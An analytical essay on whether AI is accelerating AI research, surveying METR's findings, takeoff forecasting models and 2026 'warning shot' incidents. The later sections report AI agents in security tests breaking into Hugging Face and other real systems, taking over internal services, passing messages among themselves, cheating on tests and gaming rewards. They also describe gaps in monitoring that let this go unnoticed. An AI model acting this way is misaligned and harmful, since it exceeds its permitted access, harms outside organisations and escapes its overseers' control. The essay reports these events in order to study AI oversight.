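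Code output is easier to count, but it can be just as misleading. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Someone also has to check the extra code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck.

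Still, employees could exaggerate a great deal without undermining METR's conclusion. If the true gain is sixfold instead of twelvefold, the formula gives a pace of 1.8. Even a threefold gain gives 1.4, which would be a substantial speed-up.

### Anthropic's chart of automated tasks

The chart that Narayanan discussed comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September. It sorts tasks by level of automation. At one level, AI collaborates with people. At a higher level, it leads. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes leading as making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. At the highest level, AI appears to do a task entirely by itself, and Anthropic put no tasks there.

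A zero at the highest level of automation is compatible with a large speed-up. A researcher who spends one hour directing AI through a task that used to take five has become five times as productive at it, even though the task isn't fully automated. The zero is also consistent with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

As Narayanan argued, a high figure also would not prove that research was going faster. The chart is a poor measure of research speed and is most useful for tracking how responsibility moves from people to AI.

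The same publication includes figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how Anthropic divides its computing power. Anthropic described computing power as one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify. But partway through METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic has said it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like these.

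### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

METR's second November report, published on the 20th, measures the "time horizons" of models that anyone can use (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

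An AI with a 27-hour time horizon can't necessarily do every 27-hour job at a company. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. A two-hour test task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, though an employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

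Rapid doubling also doesn't show that AI is speeding up research. If time horizons had always doubled every 3.6 months, AI would be improving very quickly but no faster than before. The earlier version of METR's chart showed a doubling about every four months, so the pace has risen by only about a tenth. Even that comparison is rough because METR has changed the tasks. The increase is much smaller than the twofold acceleration METR estimated inside Anthropic. Both results could be right, since the chart covers public models from many developers and the Anthropic estimate includes unreleased models. But the report on time horizons provides little independent support for a twofold acceleration.

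METR's tests give evidence about which parts of research AI can do. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, but did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

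Designing a useful evaluation requires some of the research taste that AI would need to lead a project. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but for now AI seems to speed up research mainly by doing work that people have already specified.

### Could something else explain the jump?

AI progress has roughly doubled in speed before, and nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

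nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread of short posts, argues that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same event arriving late. The 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed nothing like it at the time. They had a similar jump in late 2025. If each company doubled its pace once, after learning to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, AI's help with research needn't explain either jump.

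This is the best publicly available alternative explanation. It fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since Anthropic would partly have been catching up. It also fits METR's view that other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, but the evidence that persuaded it is redacted. If METR is right, AI's contribution must have grown about as much as the contribution from those other factors shrank, because progress has stayed at about the same faster pace. That could happen if reinforcement learning brought large early gains that later became harder to repeat.

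Mythos Preview was a very large improvement, which may have come partly from building a larger model. In that case, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, later models might return to a slower pace of improvement. With data from spring 2026, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on when the new trend began.

Later models have made it harder to explain the data with a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had returned to normal after Mythos, but that the unreleased models on METR's chart rule this out. A smaller acceleration is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with one jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, and found that this fit the data quite well.

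### Has the speed-up started to compound?

Even a pace multiplier of 1.2, the bottom of the range above, would mean that AI was speeding up AI research before it could do the most important parts alone. That is the first step in the "sooner" argument. If superintelligence needed five more years of research at the old pace, a constant multiplier of 1.2 would shorten the wait to 4.2 years, and one of 1.7 to 2.9 years.

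The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the multiplier continuing to rise as AI improves, and a single year of data isn't enough to tell whether it will. Suppose Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the past year. Its pace might have doubled at the start of the year and then stayed constant, or it might have risen by the same percentage each month.

| | Pace doubled once | Pace rose all year |
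|---|---|---|
| Progress in the past year, at the old pace | 2 years' worth | 2 years' worth |
| Pace today | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| Progress in the next year if the pattern continues | 2 years' worth | 7 years' worth |
| Time needed for five years' worth of progress | 2.5 years | About 10 months |

With the old trend at 15 points a year, the two patterns would never have been more than about 5 points apart on AECI during the past year. Progress is uneven, and one new model can add more than 5 points. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted on 4 December that Anthropic had disclosed an internal model that scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the best public model. According to a reply, the new model was on trend, because the company's recent pace would have produced a score of about 185 by mid-November. The new score is evidence that fast progress has continued, but not that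 it has sped up further.

AI's contribution could still be growing even if the pace of progress is constant, because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could be offsetting it. Companies also need time to finish the research that a better model makes possible, so the effects of the latest models may not yet appear in the scores.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, which Naam and Narayanan would most want to know.

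## What forecasting models say about arrival and the final stage

If AI's contribution to research keeps growing, superintelligence will arrive sooner and the final stage of progress will be faster. Forecasters can therefore use one model to estimate both the arrival date and how the pace of progress will change along the way. The model simulates AI research step by step, including AI's growing share of the work. The equations are simple, but nobody has measured most of the inputs.

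### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model measures every AI system by its effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling the efficiency therefore counts the same as doubling the chips. The length of takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that could do all of the world's jobs than to train AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

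According to the account on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson had little evidence about how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them. The brains of more and less able people differ by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. GPT-4 used about 100 times the effective compute of GPT-3, yet the improvement seemed smaller than going from 20% of jobs to all of them, which suggests a larger gap. Davidson allowed for anything from 10 times to a billion times, with values around 10,000 most likely.

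The model also needs a number for bottlenecks. Economists call it ρ, and it measures how well plentiful work of one kind can make up for scarce work of another. Suppose AI can do a share s of research tasks, that it does A times as much of that work as people used to, and that people do the rest at the old rate. Then

Speed of research = (s × A^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ)

Davidson used a ρ of −0.5, which was typical of similar cases in economics. If AI can do half the tasks, doing ten times as much of them makes research 2.3 times as fast, and doing infinitely more makes it only 4 times as fast. That ceiling rises to 16 when AI can do three-quarters of the tasks, and to 100 at nine-tenths. (The earlier arithmetic, in which automating 90% of the work made research ten times as fast, corresponds to a ρ of −1.)

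In Davidson's central forecast, research speeds up sharply around 2040 and AI can do all jobs by about 2043. Going from 20% of jobs to all of them takes about three years. Clearly superhuman AI follows 1 to 12 months later, because by then AI would make software research more than ten times as fast.

Davidson's date for AGI now looks too late. He guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, which already looked far too late when Scott Alexander described the model a few months after its release. Computing power and software have also improved faster than Davidson assumed. Running the same model with newer data gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

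The shape of the takeoff was less sensitive to the inputs than its date. When Alexander changed the amount of computing needed for AGI, the date moved but the explosion remained. To remove it, he had to assume that extra AI workers barely helped or that bottlenecks were nearly total, although the model's "conservative" settings also removed it. Alexander suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the date matches what their colleagues already believe. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because forecasters had no common opinion about its length to match.

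### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its own model in December 2025. It also uses effective compute, but it estimates the amount needed from AI's performance on tasks, whereas Davidson's estimate started from the human brain.

| Stage | What AI takes over | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | Automated Coder: a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code |
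| 2 | Research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose it alone over the world's best researchers working without AI |
| 3 | Self-improvement without people | Superintelligence: further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two |

The first stage extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI can handle tasks long enough to replace a company's programmers. Shortages of chips, money or staff could slow the trend, and AI's own help could speed it up. The trend should also steepen at some point if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length. When Kokotajlo assumed steady exponential growth instead, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

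Automating code lets a company set up experiments faster, but the experiments still need chips, so progress in the second stage depends more on choosing the right experiments. This skill is called research taste. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste makes 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments as the median researcher. AI first replaces the researchers with the worst taste, which helps only slightly. The gain becomes large when AI's taste passes that of the best people and keeps improving.

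By the third stage, people no longer contribute. Some simulated runs go from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stops accelerating, and superintelligence arrives only once more chips are available.

### When better taste leads to better taste

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* gives an argument for runaway progress based on research taste, which determines how much experimenting a given advance requires. A researcher with enough taste could infer the next design from experiments others had already run. If AI with the taste of a top human can double that taste, and the improved AI can double it again in less time, the process keeps accelerating until something changes.

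The AI Futures Model turns this into a condition with two numbers. The first, m, is how many times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The second, β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find: each doubling of software efficiency means that the next gain of the same percentage takes 2^β times as much research effort. With the number of chips and the amount of coding held constant, and efficiency S starting at 1,

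Growth rate of software efficiency ∝ S^m / S^β = S^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves, and taste alone can sustain an explosion. If m is smaller, growth slows. For example, if each doubling of efficiency makes the next gain twice as hard (β = 1) but improves taste by only about 40% (m = 0.5), progress slows by about 30% with every doubling.

The difference is easier to see in months. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months.

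| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 11.6 months | 12.0 months | Under 12 months |
| 0.8 times | 20 months | 27 months | Under 30 months |
| The same | 30 months | 60 months | No limit |
| 1.2 times | 45 months | 156 months | No limit |

In the top two rows, research would become infinitely fast after 12 or 30 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration before then. In the bottom row there is no explosion, but research still becomes 32 times as fast in less than four years.

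The bottom row was also the model's median in December 2025, using Lifland's settings. Each doubling took less time than the last in only 38% of runs, and at most about 0.7 times as long in 17%. The median run still went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in about five years, because companies keep adding chips. Lifland personally expected about two years, partly because the model leaves out how AI would improve chip-making and the wider economy.

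These results depend heavily on m, which nobody has observed directly. The modellers used the speed at which AI had passed through the human range on other skills to estimate how fast its taste improves. One reader objected that taste isn't a general ability like those, because researchers acquire it by running experiments and it goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, AI would need a steady supply of new experiments just to keep its taste current, and a company with a fixed number of chips would find it hard to double that taste.

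Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, state a related condition for software research as a whole. An explosion requires returns greater than one, meaning that doubling total research effort to date more than doubles the software's efficiency. They also consider whether limited computing power or the time needed to train new systems could prevent an explosion. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August 2026, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

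### What happened when the modellers assumed less help

The December model replaced one the same group published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Both models forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With each input at its median, the old model forecast it for January 2027 and the new one for December 2031.

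| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of the trend in time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as a limit | 1 year |

(The total is a little over three years when compared with a version of the old model in which time horizons grow at a steady exponential rate.)

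The two-year delay in the first row is the "sooner" argument in reverse. The old model did not properly account for ideas getting harder to find, and it overestimated how much AI would help on the way to full coding automation, partly because of a bug. When the modellers corrected these problems, the forecast for that milestone moved about two years later. Similarly, the 10-unit example takes 5.5 years with AI's help and 8.1 years with a quarter of that help.

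The revision suggests a realistic size for the effect of AI's help on progress. The new model put the milestone nearly seven years after the old model was published, and about two of those years came from assuming less help. But the revision can't show that the argument is true of the world, because AI's help brings progress forward in any model of this kind.

The final stage also became slower in the new model, for a similar reason. The inputs that make AI more useful before full coding automation tend to make it more useful afterwards, so early dates and fast takeoffs go together. In 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, each doubling took at most 0.7 times as long as the one before, about twice the share in all runs. Altman's 2023 argument instead linked early dates with slow takeoffs.

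Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model was right about this, partly because of the overhang argument. After a long wait, the first method that works will probably also use computing power inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for sudden improvement.

### Earlier dates through 2026

Forecasts moved earlier again almost immediately. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, and one impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one.

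By August the group had two more ways to set the date, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the second, and give a simple version with three inputs. If U is the current speed-up, V is the speed-up at which AI could replace the programmers, and U − 1 doubles every d months, then

Months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

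Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Anthropic's employees had reported a speed-up of about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study had measured a speed-up as low as 1.04, which would delay the date until spring 2030, but that figure is probably too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

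All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's settings, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The three forecasters' overall forecasts were further apart, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace their group's scenario predicted. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Later data raised the figure to about 75%.

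### The update of November 2026

The forecasts changed much more in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The resulting pace multiplier of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

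In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, all the forecasters in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks would arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
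|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
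| The AI Futures Model, using only runs with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't allow for AI speeding up research any further, so their dates may be too late. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data, its employees' impressions or METR's estimate, and an error in one of these could shift several dates together.

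The February date is especially fragile. The modellers obtained it by discarding every run that didn't match METR's figure, which left fewer than 40 runs in 1,000 with Kokotajlo's settings. That is reasonable if the model is sound and its typical inputs were wrong, but if its structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the evidence by accident. When the modellers also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this meant the multiplier had grown less steeply than in most of the remaining runs. They looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

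ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much the outcome depends on one assumption. This variant of the model divides research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether a better score will turn out to be useful in the real world, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the rate in the AI Futures Model, AI overtakes top experts in virtually everything in June 2027. If the second improves one-sixth as fast, this happens in February 2029.

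The faster rate is 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. The model's top researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so AI's judgement would go from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's in about one such year. At the slower rate, it would take about six. The slower rate fits METR's finding that AI is weaker at tasks that need judgement, though ronbodkin assumed the exact figure.

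Naam's data also give reason for caution about methods that use time horizons. Naam finds that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths implied by benchmarks were 41 times those Google measured in its own work. The gap was smaller at OpenAI, but it grew between June and October. This is evidence that AI may need to improve more than the benchmarks suggest before it can run a research programme, though it doesn't refute the other November methods.

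In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the updates were in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. When progress is accelerating, small errors in the estimated acceleration lead to large errors in the predicted date. His estimate seems a better reading of the evidence than February 2027, though it still leaves very little time.

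### If the acceleration compounds

In a simpler forecast based on the METR report, Cotra writes that if AI's speed-up of research keeps compounding, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year, so by about November 2027.

It starts from Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, as if they had ten days to work for each day that passes. Better AI should increase that gain.

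But the gain also has to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose AI makes researchers 10 times as productive today, and in a year each advance needs twice as much labour. If AI then makes them 20 times as productive, software research goes no faster than today. If it makes them 80 times as productive, they can do four times as much useful work, and research goes about twice as fast (on Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally).

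This is the same question as how m compares with β, but it covers coding and other research work as well as taste. One year of data from one company can't settle it, as the comparison of a single doubling with continuous acceleration showed. Cotra's date therefore depends on the main point in dispute.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

All these forecasts extend trends in today's AI, which is mostly large language models. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doesn't expect such models to become superintelligent. He thinks superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain, and that it will arrive abruptly. If he is right, the smooth trend could be accurate for language models but a poor guide to superintelligence.

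Byrnes argues that human intelligence has a fairly simple core. People use essentially the same brain design to run companies, design machines and prove theorems, and they can work out new skills when they need them. AI with a similar learning method could do the same, so nobody would need to develop it separately for each job. Once this kind of AI does anything impressive that language models can't, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* forecast, which implies millions.

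He thinks the gap is so small because most of the work comes before the new AI looks useful. Language models acquired many human abilities early by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. It would seem unimpressive for a long time and then pass human level quickly. Researchers who got stuck could also consult about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

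People often reply that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answers that inventors sometimes overlook valuable ideas for years, as they did with wheels on suitcases.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a stronger reply that builds on Christiano's point that a worse version comes first. Developers could combine an early version of the new method with language models, which would improve existing systems gradually. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but researchers needed many years to reach today's systems.

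Go also supports Byrnes less than it seems to. Greenblatt estimates that even with AlphaZero's method, going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best humans would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. An early brain-like AI might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Greenblatt expects a takeoff of six months to a few years, even if superintelligence finally comes from something other than language models.

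Another participant argued that because evolution works through small changes, most of the innovations behind the human brain must have been useful when they appeared, so engineers who copied them one at a time should also see gradual gains. A critic pointed out that engineers may copy them in a different order. Inventors developed the steam engine through cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern one part by part might have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

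Byrnes accepts that the new AI will work badly before it works well, but he expects the bad versions to be no better than language models, so they wouldn't change the trend. He also doubts that imitation would help, because a language model trained on a puzzling remark learns to repeat it, while a person who hears one asks what the speaker meant. Greenblatt replies that people learn a lot from each other's examples, and that developers would probably find a way to use human data if it brought results sooner.

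Greenblatt's argument is stronger for the later stages, because companies would have strong reason to use a half-finished method as soon as it helped. Neither this argument nor METR's findings can rule out a method that helps only when nearly complete. METR's findings show that language models speed up research, but not how far those models can go.

Language models could make such a jump happen sooner. Kokotajlo expects researchers to find new kinds of AI soon after AI has greatly accelerated research. That combination of AI's help and a jump gave the earliest date in the 10-unit example. If Byrnes's gap were 30 person-years, 30 people working ten times as fast as normal would close it in about five weeks.

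## Whether early warnings have led to better safety

Nearly all of these forecasts include a period when AI already causes trouble but can't yet take over. People who favour a gradual takeoff hope that warning shots during that period will lead developers to make AI safer. This could fail if a dangerous flaw causes no visible incident until it is too late, if people mistake an incident for an ordinary fault, or if a company understands the warning and carries on anyway.

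Suppose a company correctly understands 60% of incidents and fixes the underlying problem in half of those cases. Each incident then has a 30% chance of leading to a fix, and five unrelated incidents have an 83% chance of leading to at least one fix. A longer series of warnings should therefore help. But if the company misunderstands all five incidents for the same reason, they are no more useful than one.

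### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but both barriers failed. While trying to cheat on the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took some private data and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

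| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Staff investigate a security alert and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
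| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI detected the activity eight days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders connected that alert to the test and knew agents were exchanging messages. But the leaders handling the July outage didn't know that the messages existed or why they mattered.

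Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring, which picked the intrusion out from ordinary security data. The company reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't using them on these tests. It estimates that the version of those tools it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

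OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited a separate study of the agents' behaviour, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the signs in May, the June alert or the later activity inside OpenAI. The study is therefore better evidence about why the agents misbehaved than about why the company missed the warnings.

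OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and responded by pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and moving staff to safety and security work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now monitors its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had existed in June and staff had rated the alert that severe, they would have had to stop the test.

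The harm to OpenAI's research is less clear. When it restricted work on its newest models that month, extra computing power for other models made up for most of the reduction.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

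Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, identified all three incidents the next day, and published them on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the incidents. This is good evidence that one company's warning can help another. The incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer if OpenAI had kept quiet.

The search also missed a fourth intrusion, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

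Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. By 9 September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to cause harm in order to complete a task. It was most worried about Claude Mythos 5. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident involving that model with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

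The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Closing the internet connection might have been enough if the models had only been misled, but if they were reckless, Anthropic also had to change how it trained them. Its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company had made by the end of August. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It built a monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen, and asked testing partners to verify that their test environments were isolated. Anthropic also agreed to an independent METR investigation lasting at least eight weeks, in which employees may share confidential information. METR will have much more time and access than it had at OpenAI.

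The newer models behave better, though still not well. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. Anthropic can't say how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation. It also found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but some monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

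Anthropic had acted on quieter warnings before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training after a model started gaming its rewards. In April it paused changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use.

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored much of their training and everyday AI use, but paid less attention to tests in which they had deliberately removed the usual safeguards. This shared gap resembles the worst case in the opening example, where several warnings fail for the same reason.

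METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent investigators examine the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators might consider problematic, most of which had no known effect outside the companies. With so many warnings, it is hard to work out which ones matter.

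### The warning of September 2026

Some warnings concern the pace of progress rather than misbehaviour. On 28 September, a group of prominent researchers published a white paper on AI that automates its own development. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group included Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic.

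In one of their scenarios, a year of progress takes a few weeks. They estimate that once AI can do research as well as experts, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, because limited computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. But if one began, they write, "the window for action may close".

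The paper's signatories asked for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause some AI work. Their signatures show that people inside the leading companies understand this danger, but not that their employers will slow down.

California requires frontier developers to report incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will give the largest ones 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws would have made little difference to the delays of 2026, because most of the delay came before the companies recognised that anything serious had happened. OpenAI announced its role two days after detecting the activity, and Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them. Annual independent audits, which Illinois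 will require from 2028, could help more if auditors check whether companies monitor their tests.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic has a rule for recognising dangerous acceleration, and in November it announced that the rule now applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

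1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and at twice the rate it would expect without AI's help.
2. Automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling.
3. Continuing the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy measures progress in effective compute, which combines computing power and software efficiency. If each used to improve threefold in a year, effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

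Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, the policy calls for ambitious research into protecting the company's models from the best-equipped attackers. Anthropic must also log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or models. It plans systematic alignment tests, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and public reports with outside review.

None of this requires a pause. The policy recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, including a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the company's AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet those standards alone, because it fears that less careful companies would then set the pace. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training if AI reached a certain threshold and the company couldn't be sure it was safe. It dropped that pledge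 in February 2026, partly because of competition, according to Semafor.

Anthropic crossed the new threshold less than nine months later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the announcement through three versions of the company's stock-market prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

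Basing the decision on expectations makes sense, because benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The most important warnings may be hard for the public to recognise. Many more people probably heard about the Hugging Face intrusion than about this paragraph in a prospectus, but Cotra, who investigated the intrusion, considered METR's evidence of acceleration a much bigger update about AI risk.

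### Proposals to set the pace

Deliberately slowing AI development is now often called "pacing". Noah Smith writes on his blog, Noahpinion, that the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had triggered the decision. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which is weak evidence that investors don't always punish caution.

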